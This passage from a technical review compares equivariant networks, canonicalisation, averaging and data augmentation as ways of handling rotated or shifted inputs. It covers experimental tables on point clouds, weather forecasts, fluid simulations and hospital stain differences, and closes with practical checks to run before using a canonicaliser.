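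The gains were mostly limited to corruptions that resembled the training copies, and some networks got worse, with DGCNN falling from 80.6 to 78.8 per cent. In another test with a wider range of training rotations, ordinary networks still lost some accuracy under arbitrary rotation, but the loss was the same at every angle. For classification, training can therefore replace most of what invariant layers provide, as long as designers anticipate the right disturbances.

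### Training on a quarter of the orientations

Wang's study covers prediction instead of classification, compares more methods under the same conditions, and is small enough to run on a laptop. The task is to learn a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates what that list will be after the action.

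The training scenes cover only a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees about one axis. Wang then rotates the test scenes to other orientations and divides the worst error there by the error in the familiar range. A ratio of 1 means that the model is equally accurate everywhere. The ordinary networks have 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters as the Vector Neuron models and train without rotated copies:

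| Task | Ratio, Vector Neurons | Ratio, ordinary network (median) | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block in a simulator | 1.00 | 12.7 | 9.8–15.2 |
| Rotated 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 17.2 | 8.1–23.2 |
| Rotated and shifted 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 24.8 | 19–157 |

The ratio of 1.00 follows from the equal-error result for equivariant models, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. The main finding is that the ordinary network fails. In the last row, much of this failure comes from coordinates far outside the training range. The equivariant model avoids these by centring each point cloud, which is a simple form of canonicalisation.

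Wang found the same pattern in recordings of a real robot arm, which mostly points downwards. The ratio over random rotations was 1.000 for Vector Neurons and 11.4 for an ordinary network.

Errors can be equal and still be large, so the next table gives the error on 3D point clouds as the number of training examples grows. A model that always predicts "no change" would have an error of 1.

| Training examples | Vector Neurons, any orientation | Ordinary, familiar orientations | Ordinary, all orientations |
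|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.647 | 0.327 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 3.15 |

The equivariant model has no advantage on familiar orientations, and with 512 examples its error on them is twice the ordinary network's. Extra examples from the familiar range don't reliably help the ordinary network on unfamiliar orientations. When Wang trained that network for longer, its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192 as it fitted the familiar range more closely.

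The test favours Vector Neurons in one respect, because Wang generated most of the artificial motions with equivariant operations like those in the model. Natural motion may be harder for the model to represent.

### Augmentation over all or part of the group

Wang tested augmentation in a simpler setting, where the model predicts the motion directly without an encoder. An ordinary network without augmentation does even worse here, with ratios of 67 in two dimensions and 951 in three. Augmenting the training data with rotations from the whole group lowers the ratios to 1.06 and 1.46. Most of the failure therefore came from orientations missing from the training data.

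Partial coverage is much less effective, and neither a larger network nor more scenes made up for the missing rotations. Wang rotated the training data over half the circle in two dimensions and by up to 90 degrees in three, then increased both the network's width and the number of scenes 16-fold. In two dimensions the ratio rose from 29.8 to 48.9, because the error fell faster on covered orientations than on the others. In three dimensions it stayed between 41 and 106.

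Augmentation also leaves small inconsistencies between orientations. Even with full coverage, rotating the input gave results 5 to 8 per cent different from rotating the output. This may be harmless for a single prediction, but a robot's planner uses many predictions in a row. In a test where a planner turned 3D objects towards a target orientation, the ratio of unseen to seen error was 1.40 for the plain network, 1.07 with augmentation and 1.00 with Vector Neurons. The 95 per cent interval for augmentation, 1.008 to 1.119, just excludes 1.

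### Principal axes and averaging

Wang also compared two methods that leave the layers of an ordinary network unchanged. One canonicalises each input by its principal axes, and the other averages the restored outputs over a fixed set of rotations. Wang calls the second method frame averaging, but its rotations do not depend on the input, so it is closer to group averaging.

| Method | Ratio of unseen to seen error | Equivariance error | Network runs |
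|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Neurons | 1.00 | about 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Principal-axis canonicalisation | 1.00 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Average over 4 rotations | 466 | – | 4 |
| Average over 12 rotations | 96 | – | 12 |
| Average over 60 rotations | 1.16 | 0.012 | 60 |

On typical inputs, canonicalisation is as exact as the equivariant network and needs only one run. Averaging becomes competitive only with 60 rotations, which make prediction take 85 times as long. These 60 rotations map an icosahedron onto itself, and the only larger finite groups of 3D rotations are those built around a single axis. The average is exactly equivariant to these 60, but turning the object by any other rotation produces 60 new poses and a slightly different average. Frame averaging over the principal axes, as in the previous section, avoids this problem with only four runs.

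Principal axes are unstable when the input is nearly symmetric. If a flat point cloud has variances 2 and 1 along its axes, a disturbance that adds a covariance of 0.01 between them turns the axes by half the arctangent of 2 × 0.01 / (2 − 1), or about 0.6 degrees. If the variances are 1.02 and 1, the same disturbance turns the axes by 22.5 degrees. The angle grows roughly in inverse proportion to the gap between the variances, and the axes are undefined when the gap is zero. The rule for choosing the sign of an axis has similar singular cases.

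Wang's measurements fit this. As the gap shrank, the equivariance error grew roughly as the gap to the power −0.9, but it was still only 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a gap of 0.0007. The only disturbance in this test was rounding error. A real sensor introduces far larger disturbances, which is probably why Chowdhury and colleagues found that principal axes work badly with noise.

### Scenes with objects that turn separately

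A scene can change in more ways than a single object. If two chairs in a room turn independently, no rotation of the whole room restores the original view. Wang tested three models on scenes of this kind. Two of them encode each object separately, after centring it, and share the same weights between objects. The table gives the ratio of unseen to seen error when objects move to new places or turn to new orientations:

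| Model | New places | New orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Neurons, one object at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network, one object at a time | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary network, whole scene at once | 4.7 | 10.2 |

Separating the objects solves the problem of new places but not that of new orientations, for which the model also needs rotational symmetry.

A canonicaliser that uses one frame for the whole scene would have the same difficulty, since two identical chairs facing different ways look different in that frame. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe *local canonicalisation* as a remedy. Each point or atom gets its own frame, built from its surroundings, so the same local shape has the same description in any orientation. The drawback is that the same vector then has different coordinates in neighbouring frames, so the network must convert each message from one frame to the other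 to pass directions correctly.

Vector Neurons have trouble modelling interactions between the objects. When Wang made each object exert a twisting force on the other, the true motion involved cross products. On familiar orientations, the ordinary network's error was 0.07, compared with 0.30 for Vector Neurons. Across all rotations of the scene, the ordinary network's error grew by a factor of 11.7, while the error for Vector Neurons stayed constant. Adding a cross-product operation to the equivariant predictor closed about a quarter of the gap on familiar orientations and kept the symmetry exact. Wang attributes most of the remaining gap to the encoder compressing each object too much.

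### What theory promises for augmentation

Augmentation has practical advantages that accuracy tables don't show. It works with any architecture and adds no computation at prediction time. It doesn't require estimating the input's frame, so nearly symmetric objects cause no special difficulty. It also requires only the ability to generate the transformations, whereas the equivariant layers that many canonicalisers use exist only for some groups. For example, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Affine Steerable Equivariant Layer for Canonicalization of Neural Networks*, had to design a new layer to canonicalise images under general linear distortions, although their canonicaliser then outperformed augmentation.

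Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove how many examples such training needs when the labels are yes-or-no and a set of transformations leaves them unchanged. The aim is a low error under the worst transformation in the set. Their learning rule applies each transformation to the training data and chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case error on the transformed data.

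With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case error of this predictor is within ε of the best achievable if the number of examples is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here V is a *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of labels. The VC dimension of straight lines that divide the plane is 3. V is computed for the class of every predictor preceded by every transformation, so it could be much larger than the VC dimension of the predictors alone. Montasser and colleagues give cases where the predictors have a VC dimension of 1, V is arbitrarily large, and any method that must choose from these predictors needs a number of examples proportional to V.

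Rotations are a much easier case. Suppose that each predictor multiplies the input by a matrix W, which may be any matrix, and then applies some function f. A linear transformation T changes the prediction from f(Wx) to f(WTx). Since WT is also a matrix, the class already contains this function and V does not grow. A rotation of a point cloud is linear, so according to this bound, learning all rotations needs no more examples than learning without them.

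Unlike the learning rule, ordinary augmentation minimises the average error over transformations. An average of 5 per cent over eight rotations could include an error of 40 per cent at one of them. The difference disappears if some predictor is perfect under every transformation, since an average error of zero means that every error is zero. Montasser and colleagues prove that ordinary training on all the transformed copies is then enough. When no predictor is perfect and the set of transformations is finite, they alternate between training the predictor and giving more weight to the transformations on which it does badly.

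The guarantee concerns error rates over the whole dataset, so a classifier could misclassify 5 per cent of objects at each orientation, but different objects each time. An exact canonicaliser or an equivariant network would give each object the same label in every orientation. The bound also does not show that augmentation learns as quickly as a network with the symmetry built in, because such a network could need even fewer examples.

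### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

With enough data and computing power, an ordinary network might learn the symmetry well enough to make equivariant layers unnecessary. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by comparing a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. They used 400,000 simulated scenes of rigid objects colliding.

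The first experiment fixed the training compute and varied the number of distinct examples. The equivariant transformer needed fewer examples, but augmentation closed most of the gap when the ordinary transformer was trained for many epochs. The second experiment used practically unlimited data and varied the compute budget a thousandfold. The equivariant model had a lower error at every budget, even though it needs about ten times as many operations per parameter. The error was lower by a similar factor throughout, so the advantage did not shrink with scale.

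These budgets count theoretical operations. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. The equivariant model might therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, for someone who pays for computing by the hour.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) addresses this by also measuring training time, for networks that predict the forces between atoms. Its results favour equivariance more strongly. Error fell faster with compute for equivariant networks than for non-equivariant ones, and fastest for those with the richest equivariant features. For example, if one model's error scales as compute to the power −0.2 and another's as compute to the power −0.3, the ratio of the first error to the second doubles with every thousandfold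 increase in compute. Non-equivariant networks also needed augmentation to avoid overfitting when trained repeatedly on the same data.

*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports mixed results for turbulence simulations, in which networks estimate the effect of eddies too small for the simulation grid. At every dataset size, an equivariant convolutional network had a lower error than an ordinary one trained with augmentation, but a pointwise model that used a frame built from eigenvectors did worse than ordinary pointwise networks. Making a model equivariant by fixing its frame can therefore reduce accuracy by more than the symmetry improves it.

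The designers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, instead chose a simpler architecture after finding that they could leave out rotational equivariance. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite other work suggesting that strict symmetry may even hinder scaling. In comparisons involving local canonicalisation, they report that error falls faster with more data when the symmetry is built in, while augmentation can be more accurate on small datasets. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

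Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Most scaling studies report the average error on data like the training data, where a large network with full augmentation can do very well. In Wang's tests, an augmented network's error over all orientations eventually fell below that of Vector Neurons, although its predictions never became exactly consistent. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) likewise found that model size and training method can affect learned equivariance more than architecture, but that every kind of model was less equivariant on unfamiliar data. Scale is therefore a better substitute for built-in symmetry when the training rotations cover those that occur in use.

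### The four approaches side by side

Where the table below names a network, the accuracy losses come from the 2023 ModelNet40 results. "Familiar inputs" are inputs in the same orientations as the original training data.

| | Equivariant network | Canonicalisation | Averaging | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Exact for every input | Exact where the frame is well defined and the canonicaliser is equivariant | Exact for a complete finite group, approximate for a sample of rotations | Approximate, over the rotations in training |
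| Retraining | New network with special layers | Canonicaliser only, or none with a fixed rule or search | None required, though it can help | Whole predictor, or fine-tuning |
| Inference cost | One run, often with slower layers | One run plus the frame estimate, many more with a search | One run per rotation | No extra cost |
| Cost on familiar inputs | About 1 point for DGCNN, 8 for PointNet | Under 2 points with the prior, much more if canonical forms are misaligned | Can be large if the network has seen only one orientation | About 2 points for DGCNN, 11 for PointNet |
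| Characteristic failure | The layers cannot represent part of the task | The frame is wrong, or jumps on noisy and nearly symmetric inputs | Too few rotations for a continuous group | Rotations that training did not cover |

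## When the shift is not an exact symmetry

In most tests so far, researchers created the shift themselves by rotating, moving or boosting the test data, so a transformation that undoes it was certain to exist. Natural shifts can cause two problems, both of which occur in weather forecasting. The inputs may change in ways that no transformation in the group can produce, and a transformation may change the correct answer in a way that frame restoration does not reproduce.

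### Weather at a later date

Xu and colleagues tested PACE-FNO, their canonicaliser for networks that predict flows, on WeatherBench2, a benchmark for machine-learning weather forecasts. The data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The models forecast one region 72 hours ahead, predicting the temperature two metres above the ground and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The test data come from later dates than the training data and were not rotated or moved.

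The table gives root-mean-square errors. Climatology always predicts the average of the training period, and persistence predicts that nothing will change. SFNO is a version of the FNO designed for data on a sphere.

| Model | Temperature, familiar period (K) | Temperature, later period (K) | Height, familiar period (m) | Height, later period (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 2.471 | 2.504 | 66.83 | 66.53 |
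| Persistence | 2.761 | 2.804 | 71.04 | 70.53 |
| SFNO | 2.886 | 2.880 | 56.59 | 54.75 |
| FNO | 2.078 | 2.055 | 51.42 | 49.68 |
| PACE-FNO | 2.078 | 2.055 | 51.41 | 49.67 |

Xu and colleagues report that the aggregate temperature errors and correlation scores of the FNO and PACE-FNO differ by less than 0.003. The height errors differ by 0.01 to 0.03 metres, which is negligible next to errors of about 50 metres. The spread between training runs is also almost the same, so the estimator probably leaves the weather maps nearly unchanged. PACE-FNO processes about 10 per cent fewer forecasts per second than the FNO.

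The plain FNO is also slightly more accurate on the later period than on the familiar one, so there was no lost accuracy for a canonicaliser to recover. The test shows that canonicalisation did no harm here, but it gives little evidence of how well the method would work under a change of climate that raised the error.

Canonicalisation is also unlikely to help much when a weather model trained on earlier years has to forecast later ones. It needs a known transformation that takes the later atmosphere to an earlier one, and a matching rule that restores the forecast. A day in a later year has its own arrangement of fronts and pressure systems, and no rotation or translation turns it into a day from the training data. Nor is a warmer climate a shifted copy of a cooler one.

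Moving a weather system also changes what happens to it next. On a planet with the same surface everywhere, moving the whole atmosphere east would be close to a symmetry. On Earth, a storm moved 1,000 kilometres east may lose the ocean that supplies its moisture or run into mountains. Moving it north changes the effect of the Earth's rotation, which is proportional to the sine of the latitude. The effect is about 1.7 times as strong at 60 degrees as at 30. Switching to a moving frame is not an exact symmetry either, because friction slows the wind relative to the ground. Geography and rotation therefore fix a reference frame that a good forecasting model should use.

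### A residual for approximate symmetries

Some transformations are nearly symmetries. On an infinite plane, rotating a flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, gives another valid flow. Xu and colleagues simulate such flows on a periodic square, where fluid that leaves through one edge re-enters through the opposite one. A wave with one full period across the square has matching values at opposite edges, and still does after a quarter turn. After a 45-degree turn, it has only 0.71 of a period along each side, so the values no longer match.

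PACE-FNO rotates fields by combining three shears, each of which slides the rows or columns of the grid by different amounts. Together they make an exact rotation in the plane, but on the periodic square they only approximate one for most angles.

The error bound from the section on fluid flows therefore gains a fourth term, the *symmetry residual* ε_sym. Let f* be the true solution operator, x the input, z its canonical form and g the transformation that restores the output. Then

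ε_sym = the largest value of ‖f*(x) − g · f*(z)‖ over all inputs x

One can solve the equation directly from the rotated field, or solve it from the canonical field and then rotate the solution. The residual ε_sym is the largest difference between the two results. With a perfect predictor and canonicaliser, the worst error would be exactly ε_sym.

In the plane example from the first section, suppose the true function is now f*(x, y) = (x, 0.8y), which shrinks the vertical direction by a fifth. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) lie on the same orbit, and their true outputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1.6). A canonicaliser whose predictor is correct at (2, 0) returns (0, 2) for the second input, an error of 0.4.

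Training on every orientation would help only partly. If we rotate all the true answers on this orbit back into the canonical frame, they form a circle of radius 0.2 around (1.8, 0). But the predictor receives the same input, (2, 0), for every orientation, so it can return only one answer. The best choice is the centre of the circle, which always gives an error of 0.2. No equivariant model can have a smaller worst-case error on this orbit, whether its equivariance comes from a canonicaliser or from its layers.

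In the Navier–Stokes test, the models observe 10 time steps and predict the next 20. The solver computes each test flow from a rotated and shifted starting field, so the errors include the symmetry residual. The table gives mean relative errors over three training runs:

| Model | Familiar flows | Rotated and shifted flows |
|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.0377 | 0.6422 ± 0.0302 |
| FNO with augmentation | 0.0266 | 0.2840 ± 0.2001 |
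| G-FNO | 0.0459 | 0.4091 ± 0.0118 |
| PACE-FNO | 0.0129 | 0.2766 ± 0.0353 |
| PACE-FNO with refinement | 0.0129 | 0.2593 ± 0.0522 |

PACE-FNO has less than half the plain FNO's error on transformed flows, and switching off its transformations raises the error back to 0.628. But its error is only 0.007 lower than the augmented FNO's, a difference far smaller than the variation between the augmented FNO's runs. Its clearer advantages are that it varies less between runs and is more accurate on familiar flows.

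PACE-FNO's error on transformed flows is still 21 times its error on familiar ones. Xu and colleagues do not measure ε_sym separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the symmetry being only approximate. The estimator probably causes much of it, because PACE-FNO's error also rose tenfold for Poisson's equation in a ball, where rotation is an exact symmetry.

Small violations of a symmetry can also add up when a model feeds its predictions back into itself. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives a bound on this effect. Suppose each step adds a discrepancy of 0.01 between two orientations. If the system shrinks existing discrepancies by 10 per cent at every step, the bound levels off at 0.1. After 50 steps, the bound reaches 0.5 if the system leaves existing discrepancies unchanged, and about 11.6 if it enlarges them by 10 per cent at every step. An approximate symmetry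 may therefore be good enough for one prediction but not for a long forecast of a chaotic system.

### Stain differences between hospitals

Camelyon17 contains small microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Laboratories stain the tissue with two dyes to make its structure visible, but the colours vary between hospitals. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on images from three hospitals and tested them on another.

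The canonicaliser uses six numbers to describe how staining differs between hospitals, a scale and an offset for each of three colour channels. It applies them to a logarithmic measure of how much light the tissue absorbs. If d is the value in one channel, a hospital's staining might change it to 1.2d + 0.1, and the canonicaliser would undo this by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 1.2. These changes form a group as long as no scale is zero. They don't alter the tissue's shape, and a moderate change of stain should not affect whether a tumour is present.

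Treating the whole difference between hospitals as a change of stain is an approximation, because scanners may also differ in sharpness and hospitals treat different patients. The table shows accuracy on the new hospital with two kinds of classifier. LieLAC's search can start from a learned estimate or from simple colour statistics.

| Canonicaliser | FNO classifier (%) | Convolutional classifier (%) | Time per image (ms) |
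|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.95 ± 4.56 | 76.06 ± 14.46 | 0 |
| PACE-FNO | 75.27 ± 1.57 | 80.24 ± 12.14 | 0.02 |
| PACE-FNO with refinement | 83.31 ± 6.07 | 84.00 ± 14.62 | 0.60 |
| LieLAC, learned start | 80.63 ± 7.42 | 80.98 ± 6.17 | 21.85 |
| LieLAC, colour statistics | 73.04 ± 8.23 | 85.90 ± 5.86 | 4.82 |

With refinement, PACE-FNO raises the FNO classifier's accuracy by 12.36 percentage points, to 83.31 per cent. About two thirds of this gain comes from the refinement, though it did little to improve accuracy on fluid flows.

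The comparison with LieLAC is much less certain. PACE-FNO leads by 2.68 points with the FNO classifier, but each average comes from only three training runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, twice the lead. With the convolutional classifier, LieLAC leads when it starts from colour statistics. Xu and colleagues say the runs vary too much to claim statistical significance. PACE-FNO's clearest advantage is speed. Even with refinement, it is about 37 times as fast as LieLAC with a learned start.

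### When the pose is evidence

A canonicaliser can also undo a transformation correctly and still lose information. Suppose that 6s and 9s are equally common, that each is exactly the other upside down, and that one digit in a hundred is upside down. A classifier that labels each image as the digit it looks like is right 99 per cent of the time. An exact canonicaliser sends both digits to the same canonical form, so the classifier must give them the same label and is right only half the time. Real 6s and upside-down 9s differ slightly in shape, which makes the loss smaller.

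One remedy is to limit the range of rotations. If every image is tilted by less than 90 degrees, and the canonicaliser considers only tilts in that range, it cannot turn an upright 6 upside down. But these rotations do not form a group, since two turns of 60 degrees make one of 120. The equal-error result then applies only to images within the range.

The orientation of photographs raises a similar problem. A canonicaliser that leaves upright images alone loses nothing if every photograph is upright, because orientation then carries no information about the contents. But if some objects appear on their side more often than others, orientation helps to identify them, and canonicalisation can discard that information.

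In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026) study datasets in which some members of an orbit are more common than others. They call this *distributional symmetry breaking*. For example, a coffee mug in a photograph usually has its handle at the side, whereas a baseball can appear in any orientation. Some preferred orientations are only conventions, such as the way a database aligns its crystals. The true function may still be exactly equivariant, unlike in the stretched example above. They also count 6 and 9 as a case of distributional symmetry breaking, treating them as different digits that happen to look alike.

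### A classifier test for preferred poses

It is often unclear whether a dataset has preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues propose a test that needs no labels:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to every item in one half.
3. Train a small network to predict whether an item is original or transformed.
4. Measure its accuracy on new items prepared in the same way.

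If every orientation is equally common, random rotation does not change the distribution, and no network can distinguish original from rotated images with more than 50 per cent accuracy. If all the originals share a recognisable orientation, accuracy can approach 100 per cent for continuous rotations. For quarter turns, the maximum is 87.5 per cent, because one random turn in four leaves the image upright. The best network labels every upright image as original, so it correctly classifies all the originals and three quarters of the randomly rotated images.

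The test found strong alignment in several standard datasets. Its accuracy was 86.9 per cent on MNIST digits with quarter turns, close to the maximum. With continuous rotations, it was 93.9 per cent on ModelNet40 objects and 98.3 per cent on QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules. The software that generated the QM9 structures probably aligned them. The same kind of test detected, with 95 per cent accuracy, a conventional order of atoms in crystal descriptions written for a language model.

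Lawrence and colleagues then measured the effect of imposing the symmetry on ordinary, unrotated test data. QM7b is a smaller set of molecules, on which the classifier test reached 89.7 per cent. Higher numbers are better in the first two rows and lower ones in the others:

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with rotated copies | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy (%) | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
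| ModelNet40, accuracy (%) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| QM7b, dipole vector error (10⁻³ atomic units) | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9, dipole strength error (10⁻³ debye) | 275 | 245 | 131 |
| QM9, heat capacity error (mcal/mol K) | 143 | 146 | 110 |

Although all four datasets are strongly aligned, the effects differ widely. Rotated copies lower the score on ModelNet40 by 16 points but nearly halve the error for dipole vectors. The degree of alignment alone therefore does not show whether a symmetry will help.

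Whether the orientation predicts the answer matters more. To measure this, Lawrence and colleagues used an untrained equivariant network as a canonicaliser and tried to predict the label from only the rotation it estimated. On ModelNet40, this gave 12.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation removed the orientation information. On QM9, the original orientations reduced the error by only 2 to 5 per cent. Lawrence and colleagues also made an artificial version of QM7b in which every dipole points along the same axis. The orientation then contained much of the answer, and an ordinary network did better than the equivariant one.

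How a model imposes the symmetry can also matter, as Lawrence and colleagues prove for linear regression. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, only the first affects the answer, and the group flips the sign of the second. Least squares can hardly separate their effects, but the errors in the two coefficients largely cancel in the prediction. Averaging the fitted model over both signs removes the second coefficient, so the error in the first is no longer cancelled. By their formula, this makes the expected error about 25 times as large. Training on sign-flipped copies from the start avoids the problem and reduces the error. However, when there are more features than examples and the features are strongly correlated, augmentation can also do harm.

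The benefit for molecules may come from symmetry at a smaller scale. When Lawrence and colleagues cut each QM9 molecule into small neighbourhoods of atoms, the classifier test's accuracy fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. The same chemical group therefore occurs in many orientations, even though whole molecules are aligned, and an equivariant network can recognise it in all of them. A canonicaliser that rotates the whole molecule cannot provide this benefit, but local canonicalisation might.

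Lawrence and colleagues recommend equivariant methods whenever a model must handle new orientations. If the model will be used only on familiar orientations, they advise caution with these methods when the data are aligned and the orientation predicts the label.

### Breaking the symmetry by degrees

Wang tested what happens when the world itself gradually loses its symmetry. The task is again to predict the motion of 3D point clouds after training on a quarter turn of orientations. Wang added a term to the true motion that pulls each point towards the centre of the cloud along a fixed vertical axis:

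new motion = symmetric motion − b · (height above the centre) · (vertical direction)

At b = 0 the world is fully symmetric. As b rises to 0.8, Wang's measure of the non-symmetric share of the motion rises from 0 to 1.27. Once the symmetry is broken, rotating an old scene together with its answer would make the answer wrong, so the test scenes had to be new simulations.

With 512 training examples, the Vector Neuron model's error over all orientations rises from 0.438 in the symmetric world to 0.836 in the world where the symmetry is most broken. The ordinary network's error falls from 2.252 to 0.943, because the vertical pull is easy to learn without having seen new orientations. The Vector Neuron model still has the lower error well past 50 per cent breaking. At the strongest break with 256 examples, the two models' errors are nearly equal, at 0.772 and 0.797 over ten runs.

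The canonicalised model's advantage over all orientations is modest. A model that predicted no change would have an error of 1, so both models do poorly when the symmetry is most strongly broken. None of the 25 combinations of b and dataset size gives a statistically significant difference on its own, although the direction is consistent. On familiar orientations, the ordinary network is more accurate at every level of breaking. It was also trained on only a quarter turn of orientations, which made the comparison over all orientations especially hard for it.

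A further experiment by Wang used training data that covered a much wider range of orientations. On those orientations, the strongest symmetry break multiplied the Vector Neuron model's error by about 600. Under the same break, adding an ordinary network to the equivariant one, with only a weak penalty on its output, reduced the error by a factor of 431. But the error of such loosely constrained models was 52 to 71 times as large outside the covered orientations as inside. Assuming a symmetry that doesn't hold exactly can therefore still help when most orientations are missing from the training data, but it increases error when the data cover them.

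In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an equivariant model kept 88 to 97 per cent of its advantage when up to 30 per cent of the training labels were randomly corrupted. The underlying task remained symmetric, so this is not evidence that equivariance tolerates a broken symmetry.

Wang's experiment with the vertical pull did not include a canonicaliser, but part of the result carries over. An exact canonicaliser makes the combined model equivariant, so that model cannot represent the vertical pull either. It could also do worse than Vector Neurons if the canonicaliser chooses the wrong frame. However, the predictor is an ordinary network and could take the estimated rotation as an extra input. In the stretched plane example, giving the predictor the input's angle of 90 degrees would let it return the right answer, but the model would no longer be guaranteed to work at angles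 missing from its training data.

### Checks before using a canonicaliser

Several inexpensive checks can reveal these problems before anyone relies on the method:

- Compare the existing model's error on familiar and shifted data. If it hardly rises, as on WeatherBench2, a canonicaliser has little to correct.
- Test the symmetry on true answers. In a simulation, solve the equation from a transformed starting state and compare the result with the transformed solution. The difference estimates ε_sym. For images, ask people to label transformed copies.
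- Train a classifier to distinguish canonicalised training inputs from canonicalised inputs in the new setting. If it succeeds easily, the canonicaliser has not removed the whole shift, although the remaining difference may not matter for the task.
- Run the tests of Lawrence and colleagues on the training data to find out whether it has preferred poses and whether they predict the labels.
- Apply known transformations to real inputs, including noisy and nearly symmetric ones, and check that the canonical form stays the same.
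- Compare the result with a model trained on transformed copies over the expected range, and report familiar and shifted data separately. A close comparison needs more than three training runs.
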